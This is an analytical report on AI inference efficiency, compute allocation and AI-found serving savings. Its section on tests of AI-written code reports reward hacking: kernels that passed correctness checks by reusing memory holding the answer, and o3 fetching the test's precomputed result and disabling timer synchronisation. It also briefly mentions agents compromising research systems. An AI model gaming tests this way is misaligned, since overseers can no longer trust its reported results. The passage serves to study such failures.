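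How far an operator can compress the KV cache also depends on what it knows about future queries. *The risk of KV cache compression* (2026) shows that when attention is sharp enough to retrieve single tokens, a method that compresses the cache without knowing what the model will need later can't improve on the error rate of keeping a random sample. With random sampling, halving the error usually takes four times as many entries. A method that knows something about future queries can have a much lower error. This limit matters for coding agents, which may need one line of a file that seemed unimportant an hour earlier. An operator could still keep the full cache on cheap storage and fetch entries when the model needs them, which saves chip memory without discarding anything.

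Haris and Onak also proved that no non-adaptive algorithm, meaning one that chooses which entries to read before seeing any of them, can compute attention for every new token in less than linear time. For these algorithms, the work per token must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. The theorem doesn't cover adaptive methods. DeepSeek's sparse attention chooses entries by their content, but its indexer still scores the earlier tokens, so some of the work keeps growing with the text, though it takes much less compute than full attention.

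All of these theorems are about attention, so they don't apply to a model that keeps a summary of fixed size, as the LSTM did. Such a model forgets details when the text is long, however. The theorems also don't limit how far we could reduce the arithmetic that a model does with its parameters, which is most of the computation when contexts are short. For that, the only evidence we have is past progress and the brain.

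Past progress gives some reason to expect that running costs would fall more slowly if the number of chips stopped growing. Byrnes thinks the threefold yearly fall in these costs comes mostly from distillation, in which large models are used to train small ones. Small models keep improving because the large ones do, and the large ones improve partly because companies train them with more compute each year. With a fixed number of chips, the large models would improve more slowly, and eventually so would the small ones. Byrnes admits to having no experience training language models, but the argument fits the evidence that most price drops come from new models rather than cheaper serving of old ones.

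### A different kind of algorithm

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects little further efficiency from today's model designs but large gains from the design that eventually replaces them. Byrnes argues that human intelligence comes from a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and the whole design has to fit in a small genome. The same design produced farming, science and rockets, although evolution prepared people for none of them. Byrnes takes this as proof that a far better algorithm exists, and guesses that it could run at human level and speed on about one gaming graphics card. He also expects training it from scratch to take a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022.

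The savings from such a discovery would be large and sudden. Byrnes expects that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, making it superhuman will take at most 30 person-years of further research, and that a full training run will take perhaps two weeks. The other arguments for large remaining savings give no reason to expect those savings all at once.

Companies have spent billions looking for better algorithms, but Byrnes argues that they could still have missed this one. He points out that simple ideas can stay hidden for a long time, as wheels on suitcases did, and that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics that experts have worked on for generations, was still unsolved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize.

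A stronger objection is that the gain would probably arrive in stages. The first version of a brain-like algorithm would probably be much less efficient than the brain, and companies would run it on their largest clusters, or combine it with language models, long before it fitted on one graphics card. Evolution also works by small steps that each have to be useful, which suggests that the brain's method combines many ideas, and researchers might have to find them one by one.

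Byrnes answers that progress would be gradual only if some obstacle were slow to remove. Byrnes sees none, since researchers who understood the outline would fill in the details from 100,000 neuroscience papers. The history of language models partly supports this. Drawing partly on Gundlach and colleagues, Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, add up to less than tenfold. If so, researchers get close to the limit of a design soon after adopting it. However, the Transformer's own advantage took years of growing compute to reach its full size, which supports the gradual view.

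A brain-like AI might not increase the number of copies. Today's copies can share one set of parameters because those parameters stay fixed while the model works. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to keep learning as it works, so each copy would gradually develop its own parameters. If each set took up 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, an H100's memory would hold about six. OpenAI's 480,000 inference chips of autumn 2025 could then hold at most about three million copies, fewer than the four to six million streams of text they were probably producing with GPT-5. Each copy would be far more capable, though.

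## Would freed compute be spent on more copies?

After an efficiency gain, a company can run more copies, or it can keep the same number and use the spare chips for experiments, training runs, a larger model or longer reasoning. Customers waiting for capacity also compete for those chips. Serving them adds copies, but those copies do the customers' work instead of the company's research.

### How OpenAI divides its compute

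OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Epoch AI puts OpenAI's inference spending that year at $1.8 billion, or about 26% of the total. In 2025 inference accounted for roughly half. The 44% inference share used in the seven-million-worker estimate dates from that autumn, and OpenAI's accounts suggest a similar share for the whole year. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's cost of revenue, which is probably mostly inference, was $7.5 billion. That is 46% of the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing, a figure Epoch AI uses in its estimates.

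The evidence for 2026 is weaker. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, gives a projection of $14.1 billion for OpenAI's inference costs in 2026, up from $8.4 billion in 2025. Epoch AI puts the company's whole compute budget for 2026 at about $50 billion. Together these figures imply that inference would take 28% of the budget and that spending on everything else would rise about 4.5-fold in a year. The two figures may not cover the same things, since a company can account for free users separately. But if they are even roughly right, most of OpenAI's new compute is going to research, so spare chips may not go to copies.

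Final training runs use only a small part of the research budget. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research and training spending in 2024, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments, models that the companies never released, and synthetic data (training material written by models). Generating synthetic data is inference, and so is much of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the graded results. More efficient inference would therefore also free chips used for research, and researchers could use them for more experiments.

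### What happened to earlier savings

As pre-training, the phase in which a model first learns to predict text, has come to need less compute, experiments have taken more. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that new reasoning techniques let a developer match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training achieve what previously took $200 million and $2 million. Epoch AI adds that the total cost of developing a model did not necessarily fall, because of the extra compute used for experiments.

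Spending per task has also risen. Gundlach and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of running the newest models on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of achieving a fixed score fell. The newest models were larger and reasoned for longer. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning.

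The same study estimated how much progress depended on this extra spending. On the science benchmark, scores rose only about half as fast once the researchers held the cost of running the test constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference in mathematics and software engineering, possibly because reinforcement learning had improved models there without directly making them more expensive to run.

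With costs tripling each year, a fixed budget would pay for only a third as many tasks on the newest model as it did the year before. But this trend is for the most capable models, and many customers use cheaper ones. It also comes from a period when companies were adding chips quickly. If they couldn't, they might be less willing to let the cost of each task rise.

Customer demand is the better reason to expect more copies. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that token use was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce tokens was growing 3.4-fold. If both trends continued, the ratio of demand to capacity would grow 2.9-fold each year. A threefold efficiency gain would offset about one year of that growth, and a tenfold gain about two years. The demand estimate is rough because it relies on public token counts that don't show the size of the models involved. Efficiency gains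 also increase demand, since cheaper tokens make more uses worth paying for.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* described the same shortage, saying that demand for models was "growing faster than capacity" and that the main aim of the company's inference work was to serve more tokens with the same hardware. OpenAI has an obvious interest in describing its products as popular, but the interviewer in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* also mentions developers who saw usage limits and blocks on outside tools as signs of a shortage.

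Serving these customers is profitable. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If part of that compute went to research, as Epoch AI says most of it did in 2025, each dollar spent on serving customers brought in even more revenue.

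### Many cheap copies or fewer expensive ones

Extra compute per task lets a model do harder tasks, so a company might gain more by using freed compute to improve each copy's work than by adding copies. Greenblatt makes this argument in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. Earlier forecasts assumed that the first AIs to surpass top human experts would be cheap enough to run tens or hundreds of millions of human equivalents. Greenblatt considers what would happen if these AIs needed so much inference that each hour of expert work cost ten times what a human expert charges.

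Suppose a company has compute worth $15 million an hour, a human expert costs $300 an hour, and an AI expert costs ten times as much, or $3,000. The company could then run 5,000 AI experts. Greenblatt multiplies this by four because an AI can work around the clock, which gives the equivalent of 20,000 people. The earlier forecasts were at least 500 times higher.

This scarcity might not last. GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI trained only about a year and a half after GPT-4, was about 100 times cheaper and, in Greenblatt's view, perhaps as capable overall. That means costs fell roughly 20-fold a year, and Greenblatt expects automated research to speed up the decline. If costs fell 50-fold in a year, 20,000 human equivalents would become a million. Greenblatt told a commenter that the scarcity could plausibly last three months or less. By then the company could also run much more capable AIs for what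 the first experts had cost, so it would face the same choice again.

Which option is better depends on how much extra compute improves the chance of success. If a company has C units of compute and spends c on each attempt, with a probability p(c) of success, it completes

C × p(c) ÷ c

tasks. In an invented example, C is 100. On an easy task, a copy succeeds 80% of the time with one unit and 90% with ten, so the company completes 80 tasks with cheap attempts and only nine with expensive ones. On a hard task, the chances are 0.1% and 20%. The company then completes two tasks with expensive attempts, while 100 cheap attempts would most likely all fail.

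Copies that each use little compute can sometimes do hard tasks together. If a computer can check the answer, as it can with a formal proof, the company can have many copies try the same problem and keep whichever answer is right. This increases the number of copies, but they are all doing one task. Without a reliable check, the company may not be able to tell which answer is right.

The same chips can run very different numbers of copies depending on the model. Li estimates, in a report listed on Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on leading models, or billions based on efficient open ones. Switching to a more efficient model could therefore raise the count by more than a tenfold breakthrough would. Customers can already choose cheaper models. Mid-tier models offer 90% of a flagship's capability at a sixth of the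 cost, according to Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*. Companies still sell flagships, which suggests that the last 10% is worth a great deal for some work.

### Dividing a threefold saving

Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute to run a million copies and another 100 for training. A threefold saving lets it run the same million copies on 33 units, which frees 67. If it gives a share s of the freed compute to copies after a k-fold saving, the number of copies rises by a factor of

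1 + s × (k − 1)

If a breakthrough cuts the compute each copy needs to a third (k = 3), a company that uses all the freed compute for more copies can run three times as many. If it uses only a third of the freed compute this way, it can run 67% more. At that share, running ten times as many copies would require a 28-fold cut in the compute each one needs.

The table compares these choices using a formula that Epoch AI proposed in *Train once, deploy many*: output = I × T^c, where I is inference compute and T is training compute. It sets c = 1, so doubling either I or T doubles output, and assumes that the rest of the freed compute goes to training.

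| Share of freed compute given to copies | Copies | Compute for training | Output compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 million | 167 | 1.7× |
| One third | 1.7 million | 144 | 2.4× |
| Two thirds | 2.3 million | 122 | 2.9× |
| All | 3.0 million | 100 | 3.0× |

Giving everything to copies produces the most output. Under this formula, the best split between training and inference doesn't depend on how efficient inference is. At c = 1, the best split is half and half before and after the saving, so a company that already divides its compute evenly has no reason to move any.

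The result assumes that every additional copy would do work as valuable as the work already being done. With customers waiting, this is reasonable for a threefold saving. It is much less safe for a thirtyfold saving, because the company would eventually run out of such work and the remaining chips would be worth more in training. The formula also omits the advantage of having a better model than a rival, which may attract customers that no number of weaker copies could.

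### How quickly compute can move

Researchers can quickly find another use for chips, as they did at OpenAI in August 2026. In July, OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning while it improved security, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, so the company restricted work on Astra to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Allocation to other classes rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

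These percentages also imply that the other classes started with about 2.9 times as much compute as Astra, since their 17.2% rise offset 85% of Astra's 59.2% fall. Astra therefore started with about a quarter of the total, and the total fell by only about 2%.

The episode suggests that researchers at OpenAI had enough useful work waiting to fill spare chips within a week, so chips freed by an efficiency gain would probably not stay idle for long. But the figures cover only reinforcement learning for research, and moving chips from one model's experiments to another's is easier than preparing them to serve customers. Other projects were still recovering from the July pause, so some of the 17.2% rise might have happened without the new restriction.

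OpenAI also took "a bunch of compute from research" to serve users when its image generator became unexpectedly popular in March 2025, its president, Greg Brockman, recalls in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. Brockman called the decisions painful, which suggests that the research was worth doing.

### Choosing to run more AI researchers

A company that wants automated researchers can choose to spend freed compute on more copies without waiting for customers to want them. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the prospectus for its stock market listing.

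OpenAI's research staff already use many copies. By mid-August 2026, their agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. These copies probably still use a modest share of OpenAI's compute. If it had 2,000 researchers (an invented number) and each used $7,000 a day, the yearly bill would be about $5 billion, a tenth of the 2026 compute budget.

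Because copies working as AI researchers use a small share of inference compute, an efficiency gain could multiply their number many times over. Suppose a company gives 5% of its inference compute to these researchers and the rest to customers. If each copy then needs only a third as much compute, the company can maintain the same service for everyone and free two-thirds of its compute. Giving all of that to AI researchers would let it run 41 times as many of them, although its total number of copies would only triple.

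Some compute is harder to reassign. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025 served its models through other companies' cloud services, where a developer may not control the chips. For the rest, Anthropic has built software that assigns work across several types of chip and several cloud providers, which should make reassignment easier. The company would also need compute to monitor the new copies. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that safety monitoring adds 20% to OpenAI's compute use.

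An efficiency gain also lets a company run more AI researchers without taking chips from paying customers or other research. The company gives up only the revenue it could have earned by using the freed compute to serve more customers.

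## What savings have AI models found by themselves?

AI models already do some of the engineering that makes them cheaper to run. In the most detailed public account, from July 2026, OpenAI described how GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model at the time, worked on the software that serves it to customers. Sol's work on low-level chip code cut serving costs by 20%, and its experiments on speculative decoding raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. If those two gains multiply, the same chips could run about 1.4 times as many copies.

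### GPT-5.6 Sol's work on its own serving

A kernel is a small program that runs one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. The chips run the same kernels for every token, so a small saving in one kernel reduces the chip time needed for everything the model does. Fast kernels are hard to write because their speed depends on details such as where the chip keeps each number and when it fetches the next one.

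OpenAI used Sol to speed up the forward pass, the calculations that predict the next token from the text so far. Chips can sit idle between these calculations while they move data or wait for one another. Sol looked for work that the chips could do in advance, skip or do in parallel. It also rewrote the production kernels, which are used to serve customers. OpenAI says Sol did this autonomously through Codex, the company's coding tool. The 20% saving also includes other kernel improvements that OpenAI credits to Sol, and the company gives no separate figure for the rewrite.

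Sol also worked on its own draft model, the small model that guesses tokens for the large one to check. A larger draft model usually guesses better but takes longer to run. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size, structure and features. It then started and monitored the training, stepping in when hardware failed or the training became unstable. This work produced the gain of more than 15%.

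OpenAI gives no figures for Sol's other contributions. Sol analysed customer traffic, found imbalances that engineers had overlooked, and tested new ways of distributing requests among the chips. OpenAI says that better load balancing "dramatically reduced" its costs. Sol also helped tune the serving settings, such as how many requests to batch together and how to divide the model among chips. The best settings depend on the length of the prompts and answers, among other things, and engineers can't test every combination by hand. Ten settings with five options each would give almost ten million combinations. Engineers had relied on rules of thumb, but Sol could generate and test settings for each kind of workload.

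People still played a large part in this work. OpenAI's staff chose the goal of serving more tokens with the same hardware. They had also trained GPT-5.6 to write kernels in Triton and Gluon, two programming languages that OpenAI maintains. *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war* (Moyo, 2026) describes the whole process as human-supervised. Sol's autonomy seems to have varied, since OpenAI describes the kernel work as Sol's own but says Sol helped its engineers analyze traffic. The company does not disclose how many engineers took part or how often they corrected the model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the saving those engineers would have found without it.

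Checking a new kernel is difficult because computers round numbers as they calculate. In a common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice leaves the total at 2,048. Adding the two 1s first and then the 2,048 gives 2,050. A faster kernel often adds numbers in a different order, so its output can differ slightly from the old kernel's even when both are correct. A test has to tolerate such differences, so it can miss a real error. OpenAI says it has invested heavily in tools for this problem, including the open-source FpSan (Floating-Point Sanitizer). Its engineers also check that each change improves the performance of the whole serving system, not just performance in an isolated test.

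### From a lower cost to more copies

If serving costs fall by 20%, the same compute can run 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many copies. A further 15% gain raises this to 1.25 × 1.15 ≈ 1.44 times, but only if the two gains are independent and both apply to all of the serving cost, which OpenAI does not confirm.

Speculative decoding speeds up only output generation. If generating output takes half of the serving compute, a 15% gain there makes the whole system about 7% more efficient, and the combined factor is 1.34. If the 20% saving already includes the better draft model, the factor is only 1.25. The total could also be higher than 1.44, because that figure leaves out load balancing and the serving settings.

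The two published gains together lower costs by a factor of 1.44, or about 30%, which is too little to explain the 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna. It is also less than the halving of inference costs that OpenAI engineers reportedly achieved in June. If the July account describes the same work, the improvements without published figures would have to supply another factor of about 1.4. Neither OpenAI nor the press has said that it does.

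The number of similar rounds needed for a tenfold gain is

ln 10 ÷ ln 1.44 ≈ 6.3

so six rounds would fall slightly short and a seventh would pass the mark. At 1.25 per round, it would take eleven. Each round would have to find the same proportional saving in software that the earlier rounds had already improved.

Savings of this kind may run out before then. Perfect use of OpenAI's chips would multiply their output by an estimated 3.3 to 20, which leaves room for three to eight such rounds. Further savings would require a model that needs less arithmetic.

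At the estimated trend of 3.22-fold a year, software progress produces a 1.44-fold gain in less than four months. A company whose models found a gain of that size three times a year would roughly keep up with the trend.

### Earlier savings at Google and OpenAI

Google was already using AI-written improvements before 2026. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program and an automatic test scores each new version. The system keeps the best versions and gives them to the models to change further. People supply the original program and the test.

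AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. If all of that went to running models, Google could run 0.7% more copies.

AlphaEvolve also made a matrix-multiplication kernel used in training Gemini, Google's main family of models, 23% faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time, since making 5% of a job 23% faster saves about 1% of the whole. AlphaEvolve sped up another kernel, which performs attention in a model that Google runs for users, by 32%. The overall saving would again depend on that kernel's share of the model's running time.

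AlphaEvolve also found a general method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices (tables) of complex numbers that needs 48 multiplications. The best method since 1969 had needed 49. Improving on a method that old is remarkable, but used once, the new method saves only about 2% of the multiplications, so the novelty of an idea is a poor guide to how much compute it frees.

OpenAI reported a larger operational gain when it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to a passage from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) that a commenter quoted on Hacker News, Codex studied several weeks of customer traffic and wrote new rules for dividing work among the chips, which then generated tokens more than 20% faster.

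The table converts these savings into copies, assuming that each gain applies to all of the compute used for serving:

| Saving | Reported gain | Copies on the same chips |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's job-scheduling rule | 0.7% of capacity recovered | 1.007× |
| AlphaEvolve's faster training kernel | 1% less training time | No direct effect |
| Codex's load balancing for GPT-5.5 | Over 20% faster token generation | About 1.2× |
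| Sol's kernel work | 20% lower serving cost | 1.25× |
| Sol's draft-model experiments | Over 15% more efficient generation | About 1.15× |

A company that had all of these savings could run about 1.7 times as many copies if the savings multiplied perfectly. In the roughly fourteen months between the announcement of AlphaEvolve and OpenAI's account of Sol, the 3.22-fold yearly trend would have made models about four times cheaper to run. The published AI-found savings, combined across two companies, would cover roughly two-fifths of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The companies may also have had unpublished savings.

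### Tests of AI-written code

Laboratory tests have produced much larger speed-ups. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes a fixed set of correctness checks. The model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the same code four times faster.

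Anthropic warns against treating these figures as speed-ups of real training. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was. A program that uses 1% of a chip's capacity leaves room for a hundredfold gain, while one that uses 30% leaves room for little more than threefold. A 52-fold gain is therefore possible on unoptimised test code but not on code that specialists have worked on for years. The comparison between models is more informative because every model started from the same code. In eleven months, Anthropic's models went from doing slightly worse than a person given most of a day for the task to doing far better.

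*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests kernel writing more directly. It gives models 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a common programming library for AI, and asks for faster kernels. Its main measure, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which a model's kernel gives correct results and runs more than p times as fast as the original, so p = 1 counts every correct kernel that is faster at all. In early 2025, the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks. Eighteen months later, Sol was rewriting kernels for a service with a billion users, so the benchmark's first results are weak evidence about current models.

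Correctness has to be part of the measure because a program that skips the work can be extremely fast. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI said that its AI CUDA Engineer, a system for writing kernels, had made common operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outside researchers soon found that one kernel with a reported 150-fold speed-up was about three times slower than the original. Some kernels had passed the correctness check without doing the calculation, because their output reused memory that still held the right answer from the test program's own calculation. Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had exploited this flaw.

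METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a more deliberate case. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a faster kernel, the model searched the running test program for the correct answer, which the program had already calculated, and returned that. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish. Chips receive instructions in advance and carry them out later, so a timer that doesn't wait can stop before the work is done.

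A false gain like this is easier to miss in a benchmark than in a large commercial service. If a kernel skipped part of the calculation, customers would get worse answers, and if it was no faster, the company would still need as many chips. OpenAI's 20% figure is better evidence of a real saving than a hundredfold gain on a benchmark, because it measures the cost of serving from end to end. Small losses in quality are harder to rule out, since a slightly inaccurate kernel might affect only a few kinds of request.

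Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that most existing data on the automation of AI research come from capability tests, such as benchmarks, which may not reflect what happens inside a company. They propose tracking the automation and its effects directly. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released some figures of this kind.

### How much AI research do models do?

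Anthropic gives the clearest account of which tasks it has handed over to AI. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, compared with a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

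Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. It scored solutions from 0%, for a result no better than the weak supervisor's own, to 100%, for one as good as training on correct answers. Two human researchers had reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents proposed and designed all the experiments.

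That research is impressive, but the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. An AI searching for model designs that need less compute would face the same risk, because it would have to do most of its testing on small models.

Claude's judgement about what to try next is improving but is still well behind good human judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a person had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models to suggest the next step from what the person knew at the time. A second Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model to the person's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In another 127 cases, where the person's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

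OpenAI measures how much its researchers use agents. Before June 2026, the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 hours for every hour a person worked. That is equivalent to each researcher keeping roughly one agent running around the clock. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of "research output", but the figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they achieved.

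The same data show that these agents still depend on people. In the six months before OpenAI published its figures in September, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the success figures may be too favourable. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents wrote. This alone doesn't prove that agents have little influence on plans, since a plan can be one paragraph and the code that carries it out thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

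By then OpenAI had, by its own measure, built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since the company started counting in January 2025. Agents explain only part of the increase, because OpenAI's compute also grew a great deal over the same period. The company expects research as a whole to speed up by less than these measures suggest, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time.

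AI can help make a model cheaper to run well before full automation. In the system card for GPT-5.6, a document about the models' risks, OpenAI reports that none of them reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The 2025 version of its rules sets that threshold at a model as useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Sol therefore contributed to a 20% saving while still below that threshold.

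Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concluded that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities in an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term broadly, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Under that definition, both statements can be true, because AI could be doing a large share of the work while progress continues at its old pace, particularly if each further improvement takes more work than the last. Still, the October assessment is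 probably the better evidence on speed, since it is part of Google's formal safety report and addresses the question directly.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where researchers discussed how to interpret this growing use of AI. Some observers see it as a sign that fully automated research is coming. The efficiency savings published so far only partly fit that view. Models can now carry out much of an optimisation project from start to finish, but people chose the projects.

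### Many small savings

Every AI-found saving with a published effect on running costs is below twofold, which makes it routine engineering by this report's definition. In each case, the AI worked on an existing system with a clear measure of success, such as the time a kernel takes or the number of tokens a chip produces, so it could repeatedly try a change and measure the result. Sol's draft-model experiments involved real design choices, but they improved a helper model and left the main model unchanged. None of these projects produced a new design for the main model, the kind of change behind the largest savings in memory and arithmetic.

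Operators can install such savings quickly because they don't have to retrain their main model. Models can also take on work that engineers would never find time for. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes improved the service's reliability and didn't make it cheaper to run, but similar work could recover many small amounts of wasted compute.

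The public record could be misleading in either direction. OpenAI reportedly kept its June method secret even from most of its own staff, so a company might also hide a large saving that an AI had found. But companies that sell AI have good reason to publicise their models' best work, and a model that had cut its own running costs to a tenth would be a powerful advertisement. The best figure OpenAI published for Sol's work on its own serving was 20%.

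Anthropic expects models to contribute mainly through steady work. It argues that AI rarely advances through sudden insights, and that ideas on the scale of the Transformer come years apart. Most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which Claude now does well. Automating that work could bring the usual savings sooner, but a sudden tenfold saving would more likely require an idea on that scale.

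## Why might models fail to find a large saving?

The Transformer's advantage over older designs grew as developers trained it with more compute. If the next large saving also grows with compute, a model that tests ideas in small runs could try the right one, see no benefit and drop it.

### Gains that small tests miss

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) reviewed seven past advances in language models and asked whether the benefit of each depends on scale. Some changes help small and large models about equally, while others do little for a small model, or even make it worse, and help only with much more compute.

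The group estimated each advance's compute-equivalent gain in training, mostly from numbers in the papers that introduced them. In English-to-German translation, for example, the best earlier system combined several models and needed 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, while a single Transformer did better with 3.3 × 10^18, a 23-fold gain. In English-to-French translation, a larger Transformer matched a combination of older models that had used 52 times as much compute.

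| Advance | What it does | Training gain | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Processes all tokens of a text at once during training | 20–50× | Yes |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the model for each token | 7–11× | Yes |
| Sparse attention | Looks back at only some earlier tokens | 4.8–7× | Yes |
| Multi-query attention | Stores one shared set of keys and values per layer | About 1× | Yes |
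| Rotary embeddings | Represent the order of tokens by rotating lists of numbers | 1.7× | No |
| Layer normalization | Keeps the numbers inside the model in a steady range | 1.67× | No |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention in blocks that fit a chip's fastest memory | 1×, but attention runs 2–4× faster | No |

All the training gains above twofold came from advances that depend on scale. In the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), one of the researchers, attributes perhaps 99% of the total gain to these advances. That figure seems to come from comparing the multiplied gains directly. On a logarithmic scale, the numbers in the table give a share of 86% to 89%, close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues found when they retrained old designs.

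The two studies agree less on the details. XLab attributes a large gain that grows with scale to mixture-of-experts models, whereas the retraining study treats their advantage as a constant factor of two. XLab's upper figure of 11 comes from comparing the chip hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 with those for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Those models also differ in their attention, number format and training data, so the mixture-of-experts design can't account for the whole gain.

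XLab then ran tests on a scaled-down version of GPT-2. Josephson describes a model of about 165 million parameters, while the paper reports two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million. The researchers trained each version for 50,000 steps on the same collection of web text. They counted how many steps a modified version needed to reach the unmodified model's final error. A version that reached it in 25,000 steps would have a gain of two. If a modified version never reached that error, they used its lowest error as the target for both models.

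| Change to the model | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Small tests can make a change look either worse or better than it is at larger scale. An AI that tested sparse attention only on the smaller model would have concluded that sparse attention nearly doubles the compute needed for training. It might also have overrated the last three changes, whose combined gain fell by almost half when the model doubled in size, even though XLab classes them as independent of scale. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes look good only at small scale.

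These tests are too small to settle much. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has almost 15,000 times as many parameters as the larger test model. A full training run of GPT-2 in the software XLab used takes about 600,000 steps, so the results cover only the start of training. XLab also had no budget to test the sources of the two largest gains in its review, which were the Transformer, compared with its predecessors, and mixture of experts.

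Some of the published results also conflict. In the larger model, sparse attention ended with an error of 3.418, compared with 3.542 for the unmodified version. By XLab's definition, a version that beats the target error must have a gain of at least one, but the table lists sparse attention's gain as 0.96. The results for multi-query attention conflict in the same way. If the error figures are right, sparse attention was already helping at 110 million parameters, which suggests that a modestly larger test can reveal an effect that a very small one misses.

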